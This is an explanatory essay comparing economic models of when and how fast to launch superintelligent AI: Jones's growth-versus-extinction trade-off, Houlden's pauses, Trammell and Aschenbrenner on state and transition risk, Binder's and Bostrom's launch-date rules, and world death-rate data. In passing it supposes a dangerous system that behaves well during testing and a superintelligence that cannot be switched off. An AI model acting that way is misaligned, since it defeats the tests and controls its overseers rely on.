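For a cautious planner, halving the death rate is worth far more than infinite wealth. Each increase in income improves a year of life by less than the one before, but an extra year at the same standard of living is worth as much as the previous year. Longer lives can also directly offset the expected loss from extinction, because both are counted in years of life.

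The acceptable risk of 25 to 30 percent in the table comes mostly from halving the death rate. Before that change, each future year counts for 2 percent less than the one before, with 1 percent due to deaths and 1 percent due to impatience after allowing for births. Halving the death rate lowers this discount to 1.5 percent, which makes the whole future worth 2/1.5 times as much, or a third more. A 25 percent chance of losing it all would exactly cancel that gain, and higher consumption accounts for the rest of the acceptable risk. The figure depends heavily on the discount rate. When Jones discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk with halved deaths and infinite consumption rises to about 91 percent.

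That last result should not persuade anyone who cares about future generations to accept a 91 percent risk. If the birth rate stays the same, a lower death rate permanently raises population growth, and the planner counts every additional person. In a simpler example where the number of births is fixed and lifespans double, the acceptable risk is 50 percent. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

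A bigger limitation for the question of speed is that the calculations compare adopting AI with never adopting it, rather than with adopting it later. Suppose γ = 2 and an AI brings 10 percent growth, halves deaths and carries a 20 percent risk. That risk is well below the 29 percent in the table, so adopting the AI is better than never adopting it. But on the same assumptions, waiting five years is better than adopting it today if the risk falls to 18.6 percent by then. Jones accepts this, and writes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling and to apply his calculations only then. Models that include the choice of a single launch date cover this timing question directly.

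### Adding a pause

In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, written for effective altruists (EAs), Tom Houlden extends the model to include pauses. He first lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year when the AI is off. In the nearly logarithmic case, with 10 percent annual growth and 1 percent annual risk when the AI is on, this shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15 and lowers the total risk from about 31 percent to 14 percent. In another case, the planner would no longer run the AI at all. Much of the apparent justification for taking large risks came from assuming that the economy would not grow without AI.

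Houlden then supposes that a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, and that AI would bring 30 percent growth. The pause helps only if extra consumption loses value slowly, and then only with a low discount rate or a reduction in risk to 0.9 percent. At best, it adds 3.27 percent to the discounted value of the future. When it does harm, it lowers that value by around 0.4 percent.

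A pause is worth less to a more cautious planner because that planner would run the AI for less time. Under the simple stopping rule, a planner with γ = 2 would run this AI for only about five years, compared with 80 years under logarithmic utility, so lowering the yearly risk does little. This explanation depends on being able to switch the AI off again, which may not be possible with a superintelligence. If most of the risk comes at launch, the cautious planner faces all of it and gains more from a pause than these figures imply.

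Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, assuming that each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by 10 or 20 percent. His results included a five-year pause that lowered the risk to 0.6 percent and a 13-year pause that lowered it to 0.27 percent. He concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if risk fell quickly and either the discount rate was low or extra consumption kept much of its value. On 14 August 2025, Houlden announced an error in the code for these results, which had settled on answers that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed, so his published conclusion understates the case for pausing.

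Houlden also leaves out what people might learn while they wait, although Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have shown that irreversible harm can be a reason to adopt a technology slowly.

### What safety is worth in money

The same way of valuing lives gives an estimate of how much to spend on making AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values an American life at the usual $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per head, about $85,000. If the danger will come within two decades, that amounts to about 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a death rate of about 0.3 percent, though he grants nobody can be sure 4 percent was the right amount.

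These sums are what it would be worth paying to remove the risk entirely. Jones also models spending that only partly works. He assumes a 1 percent risk at the end of ten years, half of which can be removed by spending, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If the planner also cares about one future generation the size of today's population, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 percent. Over 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averages 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent is best in 65 percent of the simulations, and spending nothing is best in 33 percent, mostly where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

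These results seem inconsistent with the value of life they are based on. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the equations in the March 2025 draft treat ten years of income as one unit but enter the value of a life as 180 single years of consumption.

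If this were corrected, the risk would have to be ten times as large to justify the same spending. The draft's figure of 8.3 percent of GDP for a risk of 0.5 percent would instead apply to a risk of 5 percent. At the baseline risk of 1 percent, a planner who cared only about people now alive would spend nothing. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year would be worthwhile once the risk passed about 2.6 percent.

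The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), repeats that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most cases. With the corrected arithmetic, that holds only for people who think the risk is at least a few percent or who give weight to future generations. In a lecture later that year, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), Jones suggested a smaller sum, $100 billion, which is a third of 1 percent of American GDP. He also noted that AI companies have too little reason to spend the money because they don't bear the risk they impose on everyone else.

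### Getting through the danger faster

In Jones's models of whether to adopt AI, humanity is safe from extinction unless it adopts AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner drops that assumption in *Existential risk and growth* (2020). In his model, growth brings dangerous technologies, but it also makes people rich enough to pay for protection. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chance of surviving in the long run. But Aschenbrenner allows that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

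Thorstad objected, according to Harris's *Summary* (2023) of his paper, that this model ties risk to how much people consume, when technology is the more plausible source of the worst dangers. The later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), makes risk depend directly on technology. It separates state risk, which comes from having a technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing it. Nuclear weapons pose a state risk for as long as they exist, while an experiment that might go wrong poses a transition risk when someone performs it.

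For state risk the argument is short. If δ(A) is the yearly risk at technology level A, and technology advances at speed s(A), humanity spends 1/s(A) years on each unit of progress. Adding up the risk over all levels gives

X = ∫ δ(A)/s(A) dA, and the chance of surviving for good is e^(−X)

Faster progress reduces the risk from each stage because humanity spends less time in it. If a stage carries a yearly risk of 0.2 percent, humanity has an 82 percent chance of surviving it in 100 years of passage, and a 90 percent chance if the passage takes 50. Stopping partway would eventually lead to catastrophe, because the remaining risk would continue forever. If no later stage is safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

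To explain why later stages might be safe, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption to lower the risk. Extra consumption matters less as people get richer, so the planner gives up more of it for safety. If γ is above 1, this happens quickly enough for humanity to have some chance of surviving indefinitely; otherwise, extinction comes eventually. The same decline in the value of extra consumption that made Jones's planner reluctant to gamble on AI makes growth protective here. The argument also requires that a richer society can lower its risk without consuming less than before.

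In their illustration, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year, and today's yearly risk is 0.1 percent. Risk peaks about 25 years from now and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65 percent chance of long-run survival. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose several of these numbers to make the pattern easy to see, so the size of the effect is not an estimate.

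Their latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a strong argument against permanently stopping all technological progress, but it doesn't show that the world is now growing too slowly or that speeding up AI in particular would make people safer.

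### When speed makes AI more dangerous

Launching a superintelligence is largely a transition risk, and for such risks speed has no general advantage. If humanity is going to perform two experiments that each have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the total risk is the same whether they happen this year or ten years apart. It changes only if the pace affects how dangerous each experiment is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner capture this with an exponent ζ, so that yearly risk rises with the speed of development raised to the power ζ. Without any safety policy, doubling the speed has these effects:

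| ζ | Yearly risk | Time spent | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | half | 0.7 times as high |
| 1 | twice as high | half | unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times as high | half | twice as high |

If safety research needs time, a hurried launch is more dangerous than a slower one, which corresponds to a ζ above 1. The later version of the paper, in a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), likewise says that faster growth raises transition risk if the danger increases more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation.

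The 2024 model is more favourable to speed when a good safety policy is already in place. A brief acceleration then lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces risk. With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect, because it assumes that a single safety measure can cover any number of simultaneous experiments at no extra cost. Monitoring sewage for new viruses might work that way, but protective equipment that every laboratory needs would not. AI safety research may be more like the equipment, because work on making one system safe may not carry over to a more capable successor.

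The argument also fails if AI speeds up while protection against it does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, total risk stays finite. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, total risk grows without limit and extinction becomes certain. Their general result applies when everything accelerates at once, so it doesn't cover the differential progress that Ord describes, as when a company trains stronger models sooner while safety research and legislation keep their old pace.

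Competition could keep countries from becoming more careful as they grow richer. In a 2019 forum discussion of the original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear defeat by a rival, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. The AI companies' weak incentive to pay for safety, which Jones describes, is a failure of this kind, though governments could correct it through taxes or regulation.

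A contributor to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that speeding through probably stops making sense if the peak of the danger is high enough, as it might be with AI. But a high peak alone isn't a reason against speeding through state risk, because the higher the peak, the more it helps to spend less time there. The contributor's better point is that people could spend a larger share of their resources on safety without changing the rate of growth. If extra time or money can lower the peak, hurrying towards it gives up that chance.

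Some readers have nonetheless taken the 2024 paper as a case for faster AI. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, please!, presents the paper under a heading about a solution to AI risk and ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the greatest risk. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their argument does not oppose regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

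In the same illustration, a little safety progress would outweigh the benefit of speed. Getting ten years ahead avoids ten years of other dangers, which raises the chance of survival by about 1.1 percent of its value. If launching superintelligence today carries a 20 percent risk, ten years of safety work would make up for those dangers by lowering the launch risk to 19.1 percent. The risk would have to fall by less than half a percent of its value each year.

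## Models of the best launch date

Binder and Bostrom each built a model for choosing the launch date, a choice that Jones's model leaves out. The two models use nearly the same mathematics, but their answers can differ by decades even with identical figures for launch risk and safety progress. Binder maximises humanity's chance of survival, while Bostrom maximises the life expectancy of people now alive.

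### Waiting on behalf of humanity

In Binder's 2021 model, humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, δ, until it launches a superintelligence that removes all other dangers. Launching at time T carries the launch risk P(T), so humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

e^(−δT) × (1 − P(T))

Each further year of waiting shrinks the first factor by the proportion δ and, if safety work succeeds, enlarges the second. The best date, as before, is when the proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to δ. To get a date from this, Binder lets the launch risk fall at a steady rate r, so that P(T) = P₀e^(−rT), where P₀ is the risk of launching today. The proportional gain is then rP/(1 − P), which equals δ when

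P = δ/(δ + r)

The continuous rate r is slightly larger than the fraction by which the risk falls each year, so a risk that falls by 10 percent a year has r = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. At that rate, if the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should launch once the launch risk has fallen to about 0.94 percent.

In this model, humanity should eventually launch, however dangerous the launch is, unless the background risk falls towards zero. A constant yearly risk makes extinction certain in the end, so a launch with any chance of success is better than never launching. There is also a limit to how long it can be worth waiting. Suppose a launch today has a 50 percent chance of success and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Humanity would have only a 50 percent chance of surviving a 693-year wait, so even a perfectly safe launch at the end of it would be no better than launching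 today.

Binder notes that most decision-makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and so would use a larger δ. A government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch once the risk fell to 8.7 percent, about nine times the best level for humanity. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique might increase the danger, by lowering the risk enough for such a government to launch but not enough to make the launch worthwhile for everyone. But with steady safety progress, the government would eventually have launched at 8.7 percent without the publication, so publishing would do harm only if something would have prevented that later launch.

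### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts with a simpler choice, between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which is 0.05 to 0.08 percent. At about 0.07 percent a year, the average person would live another 1,400 years. A launch with a risk x of killing everyone then raises people's remaining life expectancy above its present 40 years if

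(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. The limit depends on how much life the launch would add. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom has told a critic that the calculation shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that it leaves out other things that matter, including people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have. He does not offer 97 percent as an acceptable level of risk. The calculation also leaves out the option of launching later. Suppose the risk is 90 percent today and falls by a tenth of its value each year. A person can expect 40 more years of life if nobody ever launches, 140 if the launch happens now, and about 796 if it happens in 15 years. Launching now is better than never launching, but life expectancy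 is more than 650 years lower than it would be with the 15-year wait.

### Choosing a date for people now alive

Bostrom's second model includes the wait. People die at a yearly rate m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. (The actual death rate is now well below one in 40, because most of the deaths are decades away.) The launch risk falls at the rate r, as in Binder's model. If the launch happens at time t, life expectancy is

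E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens as soon as the risk is no greater than

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk is 50 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year, the limit is (0.0250 − 0.0007)/(0.0250 + 0.1054), or 18.6 percent. The risk takes about 9.4 years to fall to that level.

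The best launch date comes when another year of waiting would take away as much life expectancy as it adds. At first, safety work adds about 74 years of life expectancy for each year of waiting, while the chance of dying before the launch takes away only 17.5. Once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to 18.6 percent, safety work adds only 27.5 years and the wait itself provides one year of ordinary life. The chance of dying takes away 28.5, so the gains and the loss cancel exactly. If safety work achieved nothing, r would be zero and the limit would be 97 percent, the same as in the choice between launching now and never.

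The rule sets a level of risk rather than a length of delay, so someone who repeated the calculation each year would arrive at the same date. People may be less consistent. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who means to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water and could put off the swim indefinitely. He adds that if the people in charge are never very old or very ill, each new group may have its own reasons to wait.

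The best launch date also varies from person to person. A wait of 9.4 years is best for an average person. With the same risk and rate of safety progress, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years.

### The same figures under both rules

The following comparison uses the same figures in both models. Neither Binder nor Bostrom published it. The launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and humanity's background risk is 0.1 percent a year.

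| Years until launch | Launch risk | Life expectancy of people now alive | Share of them alive at launch | Humanity's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 700 years | 100% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 29.5% | 875 years | 88% | 70.1% |
| 9.4 (Bostrom's rule) | 18.6% | 910 years | 79% | 80.6% |
| 15 | 10.3% | 876 years | 69% | 88.4% |
| 20 | 6.1% | 813 years | 61% | 92.1% |
| 37.7 (Binder's rule) | 0.9% | 565 years | 39% | 95.4% |
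| 60 | 0.1% | 343 years | 22% | 94.1% |

Under Binder's rule, humanity waits about 38 years and launches when the risk is below 1 percent. Most people now alive would be dead by then. Under Bostrom's rule, people now alive have the best possible life expectancy, but humanity's chance of success is nearly 15 percentage points lower than it could be.

Almost all of this difference comes from the background risk. Without the small m₁, Bostrom's limit would be m₀/(m₀ + r), which is Binder's formula with the death rate of individuals in place of humanity's extinction rate, and the death rate is 25 times higher. Humanity's true extinction rate would have to be far above 0.1 percent a year for the two rules to give similar waits. Even at 1 percent a year, Binder's rule would still give a wait of 16.6 years.

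Both sides could compromise without giving up much, because life expectancy changes slowly near its peak. Waiting 15 years instead of 9.4 lowers the life expectancy of people now alive by less than 4 percent and cuts the launch risk from 18.6 to 10.3 percent. If the wait were 20 years, they would keep 89 percent of their maximum life expectancy, and humanity's chance would be about three percentage points below its best. Someone who counts every future life in full would still regard those three points as an enormous loss.

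A reader of Bostrom's paper programmed the model to test the same idea. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best launch date for people now alive is eight months away, and their life expectancy is about 1,120 years. If they would accept 10 percent less, about 1,008 years, for the sake of later generations, they could wait 11 years, and the launch risk would be about 6 percent instead of nearly 19. The same sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years in every case the reader tested. The argument for an early launch in Bostrom's model therefore depends on giving later generations almost no weight.

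### Why fast and slow safety progress both favour an early launch

Bostrom found that the best wait is longest when safety work progresses at an intermediate to slow rate. If the risk falls quickly, the work is soon done and waiting longer gains little. Waiting also gains little if the risk falls very slowly, because the deaths during the wait outweigh the added safety. The next table shows the results of both rules for a starting risk of 50 percent.

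| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait for people now alive | Risk at that launch | Best wait for humanity | Risk at that launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 170 years | 9.0% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 31.8% | 64 years | 1.9% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 38 years | 0.94% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 8.4 years | 0.14% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 3.1 years | 0.04% |

If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent, the best delay for people now alive is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by around 8 percent a year. If it falls by less than about 2.3 percent a year, launching at once is best for them even at 50 percent risk, because waiting would not reduce the risk fast enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

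Slow progress justifies a long wait only if the initial risk is very high. If the risk starts at 95 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is 31.4 years. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years, an error that the same reader found.) If the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because people would gain so little by waiting.

The launch dates given by the two rules also get closer as safety work speeds up. They differ by less than a year and a half if the risk falls by 90 percent a year, but by 170 years if it falls by 1 percent a year. So whether people count only themselves or all later generations too hardly affects the launch date if safety research is very fast, but matters a great deal if it is slow.

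### What changes the date

Bostrom next changes how the model values years of life. He applies a discount rate, assumes life is better after launch than before it, and then adds diminishing marginal utility. In the first three columns of figures, the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 50%, falling by only 1% a year |
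|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | launch now |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 29.1 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | launch now |
| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good after launch | launch now | 4.1 years | 8.6 years | launch now |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, diminishing marginal utility | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 4.4 years |

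Discounting makes the best launch date later because most of the life gained from a successful launch lies centuries away. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years of life are worth about 33 years at full value, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. A successful launch therefore less than doubles the discounted value of the life they expect. In the choice between launching now and never, the highest risk of catastrophe that would still leave people better off drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends on people valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year.

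Some of the best waits in the discounted model are so long that, in practice, nobody now alive would see the launch. With a 3 percent discount rate and a risk of catastrophe that starts at 50 percent and falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 142 years. This is possible in the model because it assumes a constant death rate, under which about 3 percent of people survive that long.

The best launch date is earlier if life after launch would be better, but there is a limit. With a 3 percent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, even an infinitely good life after launch would not justify launching at a risk above 34 percent. If the risk started at 50 percent, the best launch date would still be about 3.6 years away. As in the simple launch calculation, a better life after launch also means that a failed launch loses more.

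A better life after launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent. If life after launch is only longer, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life is also twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people dislike waiting for the better life more than they dislike risking years that are mostly far in the future.

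To model diminishing marginal utility, Bostrom uses the same kind of curve as the growth models, but applies it to years of life instead of consumption. He sets γ at 0.26, a typical value from studies of how people choose between lives of different lengths. This is much lower than the 1 to 3 that economists use for consumption, and describes someone fairly willing to take risks. Bostrom says few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. A person with γ = 0.26 would also refuse, but would accept if the chance of death were just under 40 percent.

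The best launch date is less sensitive to γ here than in Jones's model. With a 50 percent initial risk that falls by 10 percent a year, raising γ to 0.9 lengthens the best wait only from 8.4 years to about 12.5. A cautious person in Jones's model can refuse the AI and stay alive, but in Bostrom's model waiting is also likely to end in death. The date varies most when safety progress is slow. As the last column shows, if a 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch at once, wait 4.4 years or wait 29.1 years, depending on assumptions that reasonable people dispute.

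### Hurrying to build it, then pausing

In the models so far, developers could launch at any time and safety work always lowered the risk at the same rate. Bostrom then separates the years before superintelligence exists from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety researchers to progress quickly early in the pause, because they can study the actual system and use its abilities in their work, and then more slowly as they solve the easier problems. In one of his eight scenarios, the risk of launching starts at 50 percent and falls as follows.

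| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 5% | 38.7% |
| First months with the system | 0.3 years | 70% | 27.0% |
| The following year | 1 year | 25% | 20.2% |
| Later years | 5 years | 5% | 15.6% |
| After that | no end | 2% | falls slowly |

The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years, until the end of the second burst. From an initial risk of 20 percent it would be about nine months, and from 95 percent five years. (These figures include the 3 percent discount rate, the doubled quality of life and the diminishing marginal utility.)

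If people could also choose how fast to build the system, they would do best to build it at once, instead of over five years, whenever the initial risk is 50 percent or less. With an initial risk of 50 percent, they would then pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26 percent, accepting six more percentage points of risk to launch five years sooner. With an initial risk of 80 percent, they would not speed up development at all. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should build the system quickly and then take their time before launching it.

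The model's best argument for speed is that an early pause wastes time that would be more useful later. But the rates of safety progress are assumptions, and the case for hurrying depends on whether the burst is real and whether developers can reach it sooner without adding danger. In this model, hurrying affects the risk only through the loss of the safety work that would have been done in the skipped years. If rushed development also produced a system that was harder to make safe, or left developers with fewer people able to study it, the gain from hurrying could disappear.

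Developers must also be able to keep the finished system unreleased while they work on it. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could use its lead over rivals to pause, but he estimates that current leads are a few months. A 1.3-year pause would therefore require rivals to stop too. If developers rushed to build the system and nobody then paused, they would have given up the earlier safety work without getting the burst of safety progress that a pause would allow. Bostrom does not claim that his models support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the launch date as the models assume.

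The world might also become more dangerous once nearly superintelligent systems exist, for example because they help people make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled to one in 20 a year during the pause, the best pause would shrink from about nine months to under four months when the initial risk is 20 percent. When the initial risk is 50 percent, the best pause would stay at 1.3 years because the burst of safety progress would still be worth waiting for.

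### If there is no single launch

Both models treat launch as one event that either kills everyone or ends the danger. Bostrom believes the same trade-offs would apply to a gradual release. The general trade-off probably would, but the best launch date could be much earlier or later.

Gradual release could make an earlier start worthwhile. Suppose half of the failures that would have killed everyone instead show up during limited use, and developers can fix them without loss. The risk of a fatal failure is then half the launch risk. In the example where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait for people now alive drops from 9.4 years to 2.8. This assumes that early failures would be visible and small enough to survive, and that developers would respond to them.

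On the other hand, a first success might not end the danger. Developers could later release more capable systems, each with its own risk. If a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction remained after launch, people could expect about 93 more years of life instead of 1,400. With less to gain from a launch, they should wait 14.4 years and launch at a risk of 11 percent.

A launch could also leave people alive but worse off than if they had died. One commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that this could happen if developers nearly succeeded in making the system safe. For example, the system might obey a few powerful people, who could then hold everyone else in permanent servitude. Both models assign every failure a value of zero. If the average failure were as bad as a success is good, the highest risk worth taking would fall by half, to 9.3 percent, and the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to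 about 16. If the average failure were only a tenth as bad, the wait would lengthen by less than a year.

### If nobody knows the risk

The formulas need a figure for today's launch risk, which nobody can measure directly. An average estimate is enough if people learn nothing while they wait, years of life count equally, and safety work lowers high and low risks at the same rate. Under those conditions, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent should choose the same date as someone who is sure it is 50 percent.

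Learning about the risk makes it possible to choose a better launch date. Bostrom models this with seven equally likely values for the initial risk, ranging from 1 to 99 percent and averaging 50 percent. Once the system exists, researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. Its chance of failing a test equals its risk at that moment.

Suppose researchers start with no safety progress and first test the system after cutting the average risk from 50 to 40 percent. If the system passes, high risks become less likely and the average falls to about 24 percent. If it fails, the average rises to 64 percent. One test changes the estimate more than the earlier safety work did, but even several passes would not show whether the risk was 10 or 20 percent.

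The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results, with no date fixed in advance. In the scenario with five years of slow safety progress before the system exists, the average wait once it exists would be 1.2 years if the initial risk was really 5 percent, 3.1 years if it was 50 percent and 5.5 years if it was 99 percent. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average launch risk from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because people no longer have to delay a system that keeps passing its tests.

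The gains from testing are modest, at most 3.6 percent of expected utility, but Bostrom modeled tests that were infrequent and fairly insensitive. He also left out how test results could help researchers decide what to work on next. However, real tests could be less reliable than his if a dangerous system behaved well during testing, because passing would then be weak evidence of safety. Bostrom also notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay when the results are bad.

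### If superintelligence is not the only way to live longer

People now alive have a reason to hurry only because they are likely to die without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine lowered the death rate before launch, the best launch date would be later. Suppose the average person had 80 years left instead of 40. With an initial risk of catastrophe of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait would lengthen from 9.4 years to 15.3, and the risk at launch would fall to 10 percent. If medicine cut the death rate to one in 1,400 a year, a launch could not lengthen anyone's life, so no risk would be worth taking for that purpose.

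Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough against ageing would justify a much longer wait, as soon as people could foresee it. If they became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence at about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years at today's death rates. But if life after launch would be much better as well as longer, people who discount the future would eventually want to launch even if nobody was dying.

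Several readers thought Bostrom should have given more attention to other routes to a longer life, such as biotechnology, research by people with enhanced intelligence, and cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later). One complained that the paper treats life extension without superintelligence as a side case and never estimates its probability. Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to make a slower launch better for people now alive, but that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and longevity research has been slow so far.

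The missing probability can be added to the model by assuming that each year there is a chance b that medicine alone cuts everyone's death rate to one in 1,400. The highest risk worth taking then becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r + b), so a higher b lowers this limit just as faster safety progress would. With b at 2 percent a year, the best wait lengthens from 9.4 years to 10.7. With b at 5 percent, which gives medicine about a 40 percent chance of succeeding within ten years, it lengthens to about 12.5. The readers were right that the paper leaves out the chance of a breakthrough, but including it moves the date by only a few years. Waiting decades longer would make sense for people now alive only once the breakthrough had happened or was clearly on its way.

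## What a year of delay costs people now alive

The case for an early launch rests mainly on the people who would die while waiting for it. Bostrom puts their number at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, and United Nations data support this figure. Statistics Times (2025) gives 61.7 million deaths for 2023 and projects 63.6 million for 2026, about 174,000 a day. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give 63 million for 2025, in a world of around 8.2 billion people. Both sources use the United Nations' 2024 *World Population Prospects*, the latest edition, so their figures for the most recent years are projections.

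The world's crude death rate, which is annual deaths divided by population, is about 0.76 percent. It is not adjusted for age, so an older population has a higher rate even if people of any given age are no more likely to die (Our World in Data, *Death rate*, 2024). The world's population is ageing, and the UN expects the rate to reach 0.95 percent by 2050.

### The break-even reduction in risk

Suppose that a successful launch of superintelligent AI would immediately end all deaths, and that every life counts equally. A year's delay would then mean the deaths of 0.76 percent of the people now alive. With 8.3 billion people in the world, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths, as many as now occur in about 16 months. So a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

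This threshold is somewhat too high if the launch is very dangerous, because some people who die during the wait would have died in a failed launch anyway. The break-even reduction is about 0.61 percentage points at a launch risk of 20 percent, and about 0.38 at 50 percent.

In the opening example, the first year of safety work lowered the risk from 20 to 17.4 percent, about four times the reduction needed. But if the risk started at 5 percent and fell by a tenth, it would drop by only half a percentage point, which is too little. At that rate of safety progress, waiting a year saves lives only if the launch risk is above about 7 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 2 or 3 percent can therefore favour speed based only on the number of lives saved.

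The loss from delay depends on how many people die and how much longer they would have lived. Counting lives makes sense if a successful launch would let everyone live for centuries, as in Bostrom's model, because a 90-year-old who missed it would lose nearly as much as a child. If the medical gain is smaller, it is fairer to count years. Suppose the launch would give ten more years to each person who would otherwise die this year. Extinction would take about 40 years from each person on average, so the break-even reduction would be only a quarter as large as when counting lives, at most 0.19 percentage points.

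### Bostrom's death rate and the actual one

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year is more than three times the actual rate. He derives it from an estimate that people have 40 years left to live, which is about right. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* puts life expectancy in 2026 at 73.8 years and the median age at 31.1, a difference of 42.7 years, which Bostrom rounds to 40.

A constant death rate can give the right average lifespan, but it puts many of the deaths too early, in the years when a launch might be delayed for more safety work. Adding up the UN's projected deaths from 2026 onward and dividing by the 8.3 billion people alive that year shows how large the error is.

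| Years from 2026 | People now alive who have died, at Bostrom's rate | The same, from UN projections | Yearly death rate of the survivors, from UN projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.77% |
| 5 | 12% | 4% | 0.87% |
| 10 | 22% | 8% | 0.98% |
| 20 | 39% | 18% | 1.28% |
| 30 | 53% | 29% | 1.67% |
| 40 | 63% | 41% | 2.20% |

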